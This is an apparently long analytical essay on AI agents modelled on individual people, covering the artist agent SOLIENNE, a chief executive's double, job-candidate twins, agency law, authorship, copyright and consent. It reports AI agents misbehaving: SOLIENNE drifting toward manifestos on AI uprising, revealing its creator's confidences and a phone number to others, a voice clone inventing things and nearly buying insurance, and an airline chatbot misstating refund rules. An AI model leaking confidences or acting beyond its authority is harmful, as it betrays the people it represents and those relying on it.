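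Goldstein and the agent SOLIENNE both described the same decision as their own. Goldstein writes that he refused to give SOLIENNE a realistic face with moving lips and used a visibly artificial image instead. Five days after the show closed, he asked the agent what it wanted, and its reply included the sentence "I held the line at Rented Gaze", about that choice. The sentence is poor evidence of who decided, because the model had his version of events and could easily retell it in the first person.

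An agent can stop matching its source person because the person changes, but in SOLIENNE's case the agent changed, more in its tone than in its images. Coronado first noticed the change in late July 2025, about a month after she began. She had been telling the agent about her adolescence, and it started to write manifestos about an AI uprising and AI slavery. Later, traces of colour appeared in its work, which had been almost entirely black and white, as Coronado's own would have been. When she asked it to design and order its own postcards, the set that arrived was slightly eerie and not what she would have chosen.

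She corrected the agent constantly at first. Then she decided that her corrections were removing what interested her most, the things she had not asked for, so she intervened less and less.

Ordinary causes could produce the drift that Coronado sees as a sign of growing independence. Stories about machines that want freedom are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model that writes daily as an AI artist may well return to that theme. An agent also rereads the work it keeps in memory, so a small change can reinforce itself. As Coronado's prompts became shorter, the underlying models had to supply more. Coronado herself thinks the agent's surroundings may have shaped its tone. One way to separate these causes would be to start several fresh copies from the same transcripts. If they all drifted in the same direction, the conversations and the underlying model would be enough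 to explain the drift.

Whether drift is a fault depends on the agent's job. Coronado wants SOLIENNE to be a counterpart, and it signs its work with its own name, so it only partly fits the definition of a model agent. An executive whose double gradually developed views of its own would have to correct it or switch it off.

The agent also repeated things Coronado had told it in confidence. Goldstein, who was working on its technical side, had his own conversations with it, and parts of her past that she had not told him, including secrets, came up in them. She then had to tell him these things herself, which she found disorienting but also liberating, and she believes it brought them closer. The outcome could have been very different if the agent had told an employer or a former husband.

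She doesn't say how it happened, but the likely reason is that Goldstein wanted SOLIENNE to have one memory across email, messaging apps, web chat and voice, and retrieval by similarity takes no account of who is asking. To keep a secret, the system would have to store with each memory who may hear it, and exclude the memories the person asking may not hear before it searches. Telling the model not to reveal a secret is a weaker protection, because the secret is already in the prompt. The agent has also given Goldstein's personal phone number to people it was in contact with.

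SOLIENNE also misidentified people. During testing it sometimes treated Coronado as an impostor, so the makers gave her a safe word. On the opening night it mistook a visitor for one of the ten people it had hired. Goldstein says he deliberately kept its memory incomplete, and he regards its forgetting as part of its character. He has a commercial interest in presenting the agent this way, since he founded Spirit Protocol, which builds infrastructure for AI artists. The event page, SOLIENNE's *RENTED GAZE*, advertised the company's launch of ten such agents alongside the show.

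### The chief executive's double

Allaire built his agent with Claude and called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". In Claude, a skill is a set of instructions and files that the model loads for a particular kind of task, so this is presumably a context-fed agent. The Straits Times reports that staff can talk to it before they bring something to him, and he describes it as open to anyone at Circle who wants "a dialogue with me".

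Once an employee asks a question, the agent does the rest without Allaire. He chose the record and decided to open the agent to the company, but approving each answer would defeat the purpose in a company of more than 1,000 people. This makes some errors very hard to notice. If the agent wrongly discourages an employee, she may drop her idea without Allaire ever hearing of it, whereas an idea it wrongly encourages will reach him and he can turn it down. The tests described earlier suggest that wrongly discouraging employees is a real risk, since models tended to miss when a person would change position in response to new conditions.

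Allaire says that the agent captures how he thinks and writes, but no employee confirms this in the article. Other evidence on such doubles comes from people with a commercial interest in them. Lenny Rachitsky, a podcast host, says that his Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, but he advises Delphi, the company whose software runs it. When the journalist asked Lennybot about a made-up business selling peanut brittle to children, it told her, in a voice much like Rachitsky's, that her real customers were the parents, which is sensible advice that many business advisers would give.

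The most credible reports come from people who wanted their doubles to work and were disappointed, because they had no reason to play them down. Lou Shipley teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School and offered them his double for meetings. "They actually want to meet me," he said, according to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026). Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, gave his double about two million words and thought the result was like magic. He hoped it would answer questions from potential customers, but it never caught on. Neither failure had much to do with how closely the double resembled the man.

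Video avatars, an older kind of stand-in, still do part of this job. A marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi used one to address her Tokyo sales team in Japanese, and a colleague's avatar presented for him at a board meeting he could not attend. These avatars only deliver a prepared message, so the person can approve every word in advance.

### Job candidates' twins

*Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026, *Fortune*) describes TwinCafe, a platform from Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI. Job seekers upload a résumé, LinkedIn profile, work samples and other documents, and get a link to a digital version of themselves to put at the top of their résumé. A recruiter could question the twin about earlier jobs or gaps between them, and keep the real interview for matters that need human judgment. Garg thinks recruiters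 might also send their own agents to question the twins, so that a company could interview every applicant.

These are a seller's predictions. Garg wants recruiters to do some of their fact-checking with the twin, but the twin has only the information the candidate uploaded. If the résumé exaggerates, the twin will repeat the exaggeration more fluently. He also says that a twin can "fill in the blanks" about career breaks, but it can do so truthfully only if the candidate has explained the break somewhere in the documents. Otherwise the model may invent a likely reason, much as the journalist's agent invented an embarrassing party, and the recruiter would judge the candidate on it.

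### The three cases compared

| | Esherick's agent | SOLIENNE | Allaire's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Past works, daily notes, photographs, but not his art ideas | Conversations with Coronado, her archive, some other material | Interviews, public writing, internal communications |
| What the agent decides | Ideas, choice of news images, production | Texts, images, whom to hire, some prices and materials | Each answer |
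| What people approve | Each release | Money, contracts, the schedule | The agent as a whole |
| Name on the output | Esherick's | SOLIENNE's | Allaire's |
| What its makers say | Close to his own ideas when it has a brief | An independent counterpart to Coronado | Captures how he thinks and writes |
| What others have seen | A few of the works | Two Paris shows and the manifestos | Nothing reported |

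None of the three has gone through a likeness test like those in the previous section, and only their makers say that the agents resemble their source persons.

### Who answers for what the agent says

In 2024 the journalist Evan Ratliff connected a clone of his voice to a phone line and told the clone little more than that it was Evan. Radiolab (2024) broadcast some of its calls, and Ratliff said it made things up and came "pretty close to buying health insurance". If it had bought a policy, the insurer would probably have expected him to pay.

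Under the law of agency, a human agent can legally bind the person they act for, called the principal, in three main ways. The agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to think that the principal wants the act done. The agent has apparent authority if the principal does something, such as giving a salesman a title and a price list, that leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. The principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by accepting it after learning of it, for example by keeping the money.

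The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not a legal agent. A human agent who promises more than they are allowed to may have to compensate the outsider, but a program owns nothing and cannot be sued, so any claim has to go to the people or companies behind it.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, a program can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 accepts such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Ratliff built the clone, gave it his name and let it make calls, so he would have struggled to argue that its calls were not attributable to him. Someone whose clone a stranger built without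 permission would have a much better defence, because they did nothing to make the insurer believe it acted for them.

The drafters of these laws had automatic ordering systems in mind. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with such a system in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading software sold digital currency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the price was an obvious mistake, but the court ruled for the seller. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court considered what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software and up to the time of the trades. That approach works less well for a language model, since the owner of a double cannot list in advance the sentences it might produce.

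The best-known decision about a chatbot's misstatement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

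Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

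The decision is a weak basis for predictions. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier rules on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) describes it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The chatbot in the case also answered questions about a company's own rules and did not represent any individual.

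A company double like Allaire's is fairly close to this. Suppose it tells an employee that her team will survive a reorganization, and she turns down another job as a result. Allaire acts for Circle, so her claim would probably be against the company rather than him personally. She would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The more the company presents the skill as a dialogue with its chief executive, the stronger her argument becomes. A clear notice that its answers are not commitments would weaken her argument, but the notice would have to appear where she reads the answer, since Air Canada's link to the correct page did not protect the airline from liability.

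Consultants who charge for their doubles, as one retail analyst does at $30 a month, are in a similar position because they owe paying customers some care. If a private person's double misstates that person's politics to a friend, the error may matter a great deal to the person but will rarely cause a loss that a court can measure. The person's main remedy is to correct it.

Job candidates have more to lose. If a candidate's twin tells a recruiter that she led a project she only worked on, she has not knowingly lied, which would usually protect her from a claim of fraud. But an employer can withdraw an offer without proving fraud, and may hold her responsible for the twin's answer because she linked to the twin on her résumé.

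SOLIENNE cannot legally sign a contract, and Goldstein writes that every payment it makes needs a human proxy. He and his lawyers have set up legal entities in Wyoming and Nevada to back it. The ten people who sent it their photographs could therefore claim their 50 USDC from those entities or the people running the show, whatever name appeared on the job advertisement. The most clearly documented false statement in the project came from Goldstein, who priced the human portraits as backlit lightboxes at $4,500 each, then learned two weeks before the opening that they were printed transparencies that the owner had to hold up to the light.

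Moffatt won largely because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An owner who doesn't keep records of an agent's conversations may first learn what it promised when the other person produces a copy.

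## Who is the author of what the agent makes

People call someone the author of a work for at least four reasons. The person may have formed its expression, by producing the particular words, shapes or sounds. They may have controlled it, by deciding what it would be and stepping in when it went wrong. They may have endorsed it, by reviewing the finished work and putting their name to it. Or they may answer for it, and have to explain, correct or pay if it does harm. A novelist working alone does all four, so nobody has to tell them apart. A president who reads out a speechwriter's text forms little of it but endorses it and answers for it.

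When a model agent makes a work, forming it, controlling it, endorsing it and answering for it can be completely separate. During the year in which Kevin Esherick is making no art himself, his agent turns news photographs into pictures every week. Suppose it made the latest one while he slept, and he has not yet opened the file. A press photographer and an image model formed most of what the picture shows, although its look comes from a method Esherick devised. He controlled it only loosely, because he chose the kind of subject and the style but not this photograph. He has not endorsed it. If the photographer objected, though, Esherick would have to answer for it, because he set the agent to work.

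An artist may see a picture that an agent modelled on him has already made, like it and sign it. Signing does not change the picture, so anyone who thinks it makes him the author has to explain how approval can do that after the fact. A fair answer is that his approval makes the picture part of his body of work, which is what collectors and critics mostly want to know, but does not make him the one who formed it.

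The agent modelled on Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, is a harder case because he will never see most of its answers to employees. He has endorsed the agent in general but not its individual answers. He or his company is responsible for what it tells people, but he is hardly the author of those answers in the other senses of the word.

### The source person as author

The best case for calling the source person the author is that artists already get credit for work other people make. Esherick told Meier that he sees his agent as a possible future for the studio assistant. In his example, Jeff Koons employs a hundred people, but an artist could instead have a swarm of AI agents that can identify which ideas are most likely to come from that artist. Museums credit Koons with sculptures that his assistants made. Conceptual artists go further. Sol LeWitt wrote in 1967 that "the idea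 becomes a machine that makes the art", and other people drew his wall drawings from his written instructions.

In one respect, the owner of an agent has a stronger claim to authorship than Koons does. A human assistant has their own style and career and might one day want some of the credit, but the agent has no career and learned its methods from the artist. Esherick's weekly pictures, for example, look like old video games because of a decision he made.

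The comparison is weaker on control, because LeWitt wrote instructions for each drawing and Koons can send a sculpture back. Esherick's agent also produces ideas, such as the SHL0MS rumour, which Esherick told Meier came entirely from the model. A conceptual artist who defends delegating the execution because only the idea counts cannot easily delegate the idea as well. Esherick can reply that he recognized the idea as exactly what he would have wanted, but curators also endorse other people's good ideas without becoming their authors.

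### A work with no author

Assis reports that Esherick, at his New York exhibition, asked "what if there was never an author to begin with?" instead of the familiar question of what happens after the author's death. That question goes back to the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued in 1967 that readers should stop looking to an author's intentions for the meaning of a text. Barthes could assume that somebody had written the text. When an agent writes a letter overnight, a reader may wonder why it uses "gloomy" instead of "sad", but no person made that choice.

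Someone may still be the author by having framed the work. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an art exhibition under the title *Fountain*. He was the author of that gesture, although he had not made the urinal. On this view Esherick is plainly the author of his year-long performance, and the pictures are things that happen during it.

The obvious difficulty for the no-author view is that the pictures, unlike a found object such as the urinal, resemble Esherick's earlier work because he made that work. A defender can reply that the resemblance has a cause but no author, as when a daughter's handwriting looks like her father's although he wrote none of her letters. That seems right for a work its owner never looks at, but it becomes less convincing the more the owner chooses, edits and rejects. Even if a work has no author, its owner can still be responsible for it,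 as a dog's owner is for a bite.

### Authorship in a relationship

Kristi Coronado, whose agent SOLIENNE signs its own work, says on her website that "the relationship between the human and the agent is the art", and that the agent's output is not. She told Whitewall that in the first month she wasn't thinking about authorship. She was lonely, and sharing her life with the agent felt necessary. In her interview with Estorick, she called training on her own archive "inheritance", in contrast with AI art that takes other people's images without asking, and said that collectors were buying something with "a single, accountable lineage".

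Her account describes the process better than a single byline would. What she told the agent shaped its replies, and its replies affected what she told it next, much as in a long exchange of letters, where both writers are authors.

Treating the relationship as the art doesn't explain the individual works. The manifestos and prints would then be records of the relationship, like photographs of a performance, but somebody still formed each manifesto, and collectors buy the prints. SOLIENNE also has more than one lineage, because it runs on Claude. Coronado's word "inheritance" may fit better than intended, because heirs are separate people who decide for themselves what to do with the estate.

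Shared authorship also normally involves two parties who can each refuse, take blame and hold the other to an agreement. The Costa Rican artist Allanweird signs his pictures "Allanweird + Rocket", after a ChatGPT persona that he has shaped over years of conversation. Schrader (2026), in *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit*, asked the persona for the strongest argument against giving it credit. It replied that the byline could wrongly suggest "two independently situated artists". A language model will argue against almost anything on request, so the reply is not an admission, but the argument is a good one, because the persona's instructions, its knowledge of the work and the decision to publish all come from Allanweird's side.

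Listing who did what, as film credits do, would mislead less than naming one or two authors, and it would let readers decide which contributions count as authorship. Goldstein comes close to this when he writes that SOLIENNE chose and titled the works in its Paris show, that Coronado trained its emotional intelligence, and that he himself built the infrastructure.

### The past self

A person arguably does not become the author of an agent's work just because the agent was trained on their personal record. Suppose a woman kept diaries at 25 and, at 45, owns an agent trained on them, which writes an essay without her involvement. Her younger self did not write the essay and could not have imagined it. A teacher who forms a pupil's style does not become the author of the pupil's books, and it is hard to see why the woman's younger self should have a better claim to the essay.

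One reply is that all writers depend on their younger selves. A novelist of 45 uses vocabulary and habits she acquired at 25, and nobody lists the 25-year-old as co-author. But the novelist constantly strikes out phrases that no longer sound right to her, mostly without noticing, and nobody does this while the agent writes. This matters more the older the record is and the more its owner has changed.

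A better reply is that building the agent is something the person does now. The builder chooses what goes into the record, sets the brief and starts the agent. John Cage composed *Music of Changes* in 1951 by tossing coins to select from charts he had prepared, and people call him its composer because he designed the procedure and accepted the results. An agent's builder can claim authorship on similar grounds. The claim is strong if the procedure is specific and weak if the builder only uploads a mailbox and presses a button.

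This reply does not support a claim to authorship by a source person who did not build the agent. Such a person contributed only a record written for other purposes, so the objection seems to succeed against them. They may have a right to complain about the agent or to be paid, but the record alone does not make them the author of the agent's work.

### "Homages"

Esherick's series *Homages* tests this, because its builder and its source persons are different people. He trained image models on the work of some of his favourite contemporary artists, including Salman Toor, Petra Cortright, Trevor Paglen and Beeple, and made new works in their styles. The models copied only style and did not act by themselves, so they were not model agents, but the series still separates the builder's claim to credit from the source person's. An artist who builds an agent from his own work has both claims.

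Esherick offered the artists his entire share of the proceeds from any piece they wanted to claim, which would make them, financially, the artist of that work. Nobody accepted the money. Beeple and Esherick both signed the piece in Beeple's style, but Esherick told Meier that Beeple wasn't interested in the roughly $1,750 it would have earned him. Paglen came to the exhibition but didn't claim a piece.

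Esherick regards Beeple as a co-author. He describes authorship as a spectrum that includes them both, Beeple because the work derives from the visual language he developed, and Esherick because, like Duchamp, he framed the work and created the conditions for it. But the reason he gives for Beeple applies equally to Paglen, whose style a model had also learned, and Esherick does not call Paglen a co-author. The difference between the two men is the signature. If supplying a style were enough, Paglen would be part-author of a picture he neither made nor approved, and anyone with a recognizable style could become the author of things they detest.

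A signature is also not enough by itself, since signing a friend's painting does not make you its painter. A source person who did not build the model seems to be the author only if the work draws on what they made and they accept it as theirs. Beeple meets both conditions. One signature is weak evidence of what artists in general would want, and $1,750 is little temptation to Beeple, but his response shows that an artist can want the credit and not the money.

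### Why pictures and not prose

Esherick won't let a model write for him, because finding the words matters to him as brushstrokes matter to a painter. He also argues that writing depends on lived context. He has known SHL0MS for five years and absorbed many small moments that nobody wrote down and no model can reconstruct.

Meier objected that a visual artist also gathers experience by moving through the world, so the agent lacks the same thing in visual art as in writing. She was right, and his answer, that he keeps finding ways to give the model more context, would apply to writing too. The two do differ in their craft. He locates the work of his visual art in the idea, so he can let the agent form the expression and still regard the result as his, whereas in his writing, forming the expression is the work.

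The line therefore has little to do with whether the work is pictures or prose. A painter who cares about brushwork would refuse the help that Esherick accepts, and a manager who writes only to announce decisions could give up writing letters without feeling a loss. Esherick's own agent has produced prose: for a group show, it trained a model on the writing of a fellow artist, Quasimatt, and generated new entries for his blog. Esherick could accept these because the idea of the homage was the work and the sentences were its material.

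He went to the other extreme in *After Marina*, where an actress in prosthetics sat in a replica of the chair that Marina Abramović used for her performance *The Artist Is Present*. Abramović's work consisted of her being there, so nobody else can create its expression, however exact the copy.

### How makers feel about the result

Other makers also seem to feel less attached to work they made with AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three studies with a total of 651 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant recalled and rated one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the British study, the 250 participants rated how much the work contained their love at 5.60 out of 7 for solo work and 3.92 for AI-assisted work. The gap was smaller in an American study of 200 people (5.81 against 4.69). The British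 participants also felt more authentic, or true to themselves, when making the solo work (6.21 against 4.97), but they rated its quality only slightly higher (5.38 against 4.92).

Carson and colleagues calculated that, in the British study, the difference in love statistically accounted for about 55% of the difference in authenticity. To try to change how much love people felt, they asked some to dwell on the passionate parts of making their solo work and others on the dull parts. The ratings barely moved, so love may not be the cause.

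The comparison has other problems. People were rating different works, and in the British study 59 of the solo works were crafts, hobbies or home projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones. A hand-knitted scarf would probably score higher for love than a poster, whether or not AI helped design the poster. Most importantly for agents modelled on one person, Carson and colleagues asked about AI help in general, and makers might feel differently about a model trained on their own work.

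In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with suggestions from a language model, and a cover letter with suggestions from a model presented as a writing coach called Emma. Compared with the email, participants' sense that the text was their own fell by about 1.0 point out of 7 for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. For half the participants, the model tailored its suggestions to a short sample of their earlier writing. This restored about 0.43 points of their sense of ownership, and they also used more of the suggestions, by about five percentage points.

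Each kind of help was tested with a different kind of document, so some of the drop may be because people feel closer to an email than to a proposal. The evidence for the gain from personalization is stronger, because it comes from comparing people doing the same tasks. It suggests that matching a person's style restores a little under half of what is lost with AI help, at least when the AI suggests single sentences and the person writes the rest. This may not hold for a model agent that writes the whole letter, because its owner has much less to do.

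An older experiment with postcards, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), found that personalization did not increase participants' sense of ownership of the texts. Still, participants usually did not name the AI as an author when they published them. People evidently sign things they do not feel they wrote, so a name on an agent's output is weak evidence of how its owner regards it.

### How other people assign credit and blame

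Other people are more generous, at least when the model has learned from its user. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame an invented character, Robin, deserved for a blog post that Robin published after only skimming it. Some participants read that Robin had written the post by hand from information on the internet, and others that Robin had used a standard language model or one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation.

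| Compared with writing by hand | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalized model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalized model | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

Robin received much less credit for using a standard model in every country. The loss with a personalized model was much smaller and not statistically significant in any country. Earp and colleagues describe the credit with a personalized model as about the same as for work by hand. That may be a little too strong, because credit was lower in all three countries and the difference came close to significance in China. The personalized model's advantage over the standard one was also not significant in China. In Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the data on writing by hand, Robin received 17.6 points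 more credit with the personalized model than with the standard one.

Only British participants blamed Robin significantly more for using AI than for writing by hand, and whether the model was personalized or standard made little difference to them. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalized model than the standard one, but the difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

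Participants did count earlier work towards the new post, which bears on the objection about the past self. Some said that the post would not exist without what Robin had written before. The objection may still be right, but most people apparently do not share it. However, participants were rating credit for a useful result, which is broader than authorship, and the data come from the summer of 2023, when few people had used a personalized model. Robin also looked at the post briefly before publishing it, and nobody asked participants about a post that Robin never saw.

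*Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on the authorship of pictures. The researchers asked 774 British participants to judge identical paintings. They told some participants that the artist had painted the picture by hand, others that the artist had used a standard image generator, and others that the artist had used one personalized to the artist's own work. Participants gave the artist more credit, and were more willing to call the artist the author, when the generator was personalized than when it was standard, but they did not find the picture more beautiful and were not more willing to call it "true art". Unlike the readers who preferred fine-tuned prose in a blind comparison, these participants were told how each work was made, and this changed their view of the artist more than their view of the picture.

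### Copyright

Earp and colleagues suggest that users of personalized models may find it easier to claim intellectual property in what the models produce, because such rights depend on the skill and labour involved. American copyright law gives this argument little support. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because copyright requires original expression, however much work went into compiling the directory.

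US copyright law also requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his program, the Creativity Machine, and listed the program as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The judges held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, which leaves it free to take up the question later (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

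The studio assistant is a poor guide to the law, which requires a human author "in the first instance". An American employer can count as the legal author of what an employee makes, but only if a human being made it. No human being wrote the sentences that an agent produces overnight, so the owner has no authorship to acquire.

Thaler's defeat leaves open whether a person who makes and uses a machine is the author of what it produces. He wanted the machine recognized as the creator and did not claim copyright as a human using a tool, as The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains. He later argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges declined to consider this because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office in time, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright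 Decisions on AI Works*. Someone who built an agent from their own writing would rely on much the same argument.

In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that existing law is adequate for such claims and that people keep the copyright in whatever they contribute themselves. In its view, prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the expression, and revising a prompt many times produces more outputs without adding control. A user can protect a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, changes made to it by hand, and any work of their own that remains perceptible in the output. The Office had already applied this approach to Kristina Kashtanova's graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and the arrangement but lost it in the pictures, which were made with the image generator Midjourney.

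Jason Allen is challenging that approach in a federal court in Colorado. He won a state fair prize with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney using, by his account, at least 624 prompts, and he refused to exclude the generated parts from his claim. In August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial, comparing his use of AI to the use of a camera. In January 2026 the government asked the judge to uphold the Office's refusal to register the work, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office argues that the dispute is about human authorship and not hostility to AI. The judge does not appear to have ruled, as the coverage in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* ends with that brief.

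An agent's owner could make a serious comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light. The owner could argue that a carefully chosen personal record likewise narrows what the model can produce until the result reflects the owner. But Sarony arranged that particular picture, while a record influences the style of everything the agent makes without deciding any one piece, and copyright does not protect style. A judge who rejects Allen's claim would probably reject this one too, though neither Allen's case nor Thaler's decides it.

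Training an agent on one's own work therefore probably changes who owns the output only where the old expression survives in it. If the agent reuses a paragraph from an essay its owner published in 2019, she still owns that paragraph, but she does not own the new sentences around it, however much they sound like her. She would have a stronger claim if she gave the agent a rough draft to finish, because her draft would remain visible in the result. Even a quick draft may therefore count for more than years of archived work used for training. She would also have a claim to whatever she rewrote. If she publishes the agent's essay unedited, anyone in the United States is probably free to copy it. Beeple's signature on the *Homages* print would not, by itself, give him copyright in it.

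In 2020, India's copyright office registered a work with an AI tool as co-author alongside the tool's owner, Ankit Sahni. The office threatened to cancel the registration in 2021, Sahni answered that it had no power to do so, and the office then stopped responding, according to Managing IP's 2023 article *Why there's hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling*.

Britain took a different approach in its 1988 copyright act. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the act treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. In December 2024 the government asked the public whether to drop this rule, and lawyers disagree about whether such a work can count as original. But under the act's wording, Esherick would have a fair claim to be the author of the pictures he has never seen, because he trained his agent and set it running.

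## Whose consent is needed

An artist who trains an agent on his own work has agreed to be copied, but he may still need other people's consent. Friends and colleagues wrote much of a typical personal record, an employer or a messaging company may hold the record, and other people will have to deal with the agent once it starts work.

### What the source person agrees to

Suppose a firm asks a retiring engineer whether it can build an agent from her emails so that her successors can question it about old projects. She may happily agree, but three years later she may be appalled to learn that the agent now writes references for her former colleagues, or that a competitor bought it with the firm. A single general permission could cover all of this, so a useful agreement has to be more specific.

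| Subject | What she and the firm should settle |
|---|---|
| Training | Which messages go in, and whether the firm only searches them or also fine-tunes a model on them |
| Use | Who may question the agent, about what, and whether it may act or only answer |
| Drift | Who compares the agent with her, and what happens if it no longer resembles her |
| Sale | Whether a buyer of the firm gets the agent too |
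| Withdrawal | What the firm must delete if she changes her mind, and how quickly |
| Death | Whether the agent stops, and who decides if she left no instructions |

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle", meaning one that people with very different moral views could accept. It permits creating and using a digital duplicate if five conditions hold: the source person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use; it does at least some good; the people who deal with it know what it is; somebody has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks; and the situation does not call for the real person, as an evening's conversation with a spouse does.

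Danaher and Nyholm take informed consent to mean that people know who is copying them and why, and can try out the copy before anyone else meets it. The person copied may withdraw at any time, and the builder must ask them again before changing the agent's purpose. Danaher and Nyholm hold that meeting all five of their conditions is enough to make an agent acceptable, but not that every acceptable agent must meet all five. For example, the agent in the Personal Imitation Game failed the condition about openness, because the lead author's friends did not know about it until the researchers told them afterwards. But a university ethics board had authorized the deception, and few people would call the experiment wrong.

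The principle works well in simple cases. Danaher and Nyholm judge that the fine-tuned model of Daniel Dennett passes, because he agreed to it and to the researchers' planned uses. Jeremy Allaire's double probably passes for ordinary questions, but probably not when an employee asks whether she is about to lose her job.

Requiring the builder to ask for consent again before a planned change works less well for drift. For example, nobody planned the manifestos about AI slavery that SOLIENNE began to write. If consent lapsed every year unless the source person tried the agent and renewed it, the person would at least find out about such changes.

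The principle's most serious gap is that it requires consent only from the person copied. Suppose a divorced man builds an agent of himself from ten years of messages, half of them written by his former wife. He consents, and everyone who meets the agent knows what it is. Her objection then counts only as a risk for him to reduce, and he may decide he has reduced it enough. If she has a right to be asked, the five conditions are not sufficient.

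Danaher and Nyholm expect the risk condition to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to recall. A source person who withdraws consent may still be unable to reach a copy on a stranger's server. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* therefore proposes backing the principle with enforceable legal rights and data systems built to support them.

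### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing program that claims 40 million daily users, launched a feature that named hundreds of people as its experts without asking them. The journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how it worked. A subscriber paying $12 a month uploaded a text and saw the message "finding experts to review your piece". Short comments then appeared beside the text under the experts' names, such as "Sharpen the opening" under Angwin's. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, with an example that the user could insert. The other experts included Stephen King and a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) reports that some of the people named were dead.

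Angwin learned about it from an article that Casey Newton, another of the journalists named, published on 9 March 2026. Two days later Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, announced that it was switching the feature off, and Angwin sued the company the same day in a federal court in New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized and said the company was working on a better version, but told Times Higher Education that the legal claims were without merit. Judge John G. Koeltl has the case. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no coverage after the filing.

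Expert Review was a crude model agent, since it gave advice in place of particular people, but it may not have used a personal record at all. Angwin alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work. Mehrotra says the feature drew on publicly available information through other companies' language models. If he is right, the likeness came from those models' original training, and nobody gathered a file on Angwin that she could have refused to supply. Anyone with a chatbot can imitate a well-known writer in the same way. A rule that requires consent only before someone collects a record would therefore not cover this case. Angwin's complaint relies instead on the use of her name.

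John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, agreed to something much narrower. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose chatbot uses contracted commentary like his verbatim in conversations with readers. He knew what the recordings were for, and a chatbot that only quotes him cannot attribute to him a sentence he never said, though it also has no commentary of his on questions he did not foresee. Grammarly defended its suggestions as merely inspired by the experts, a defence Kaag called "garbage". He has a stake in the rival approach, but the experts' names had no obvious purpose except to make the advice more credible.

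### The other people in the record

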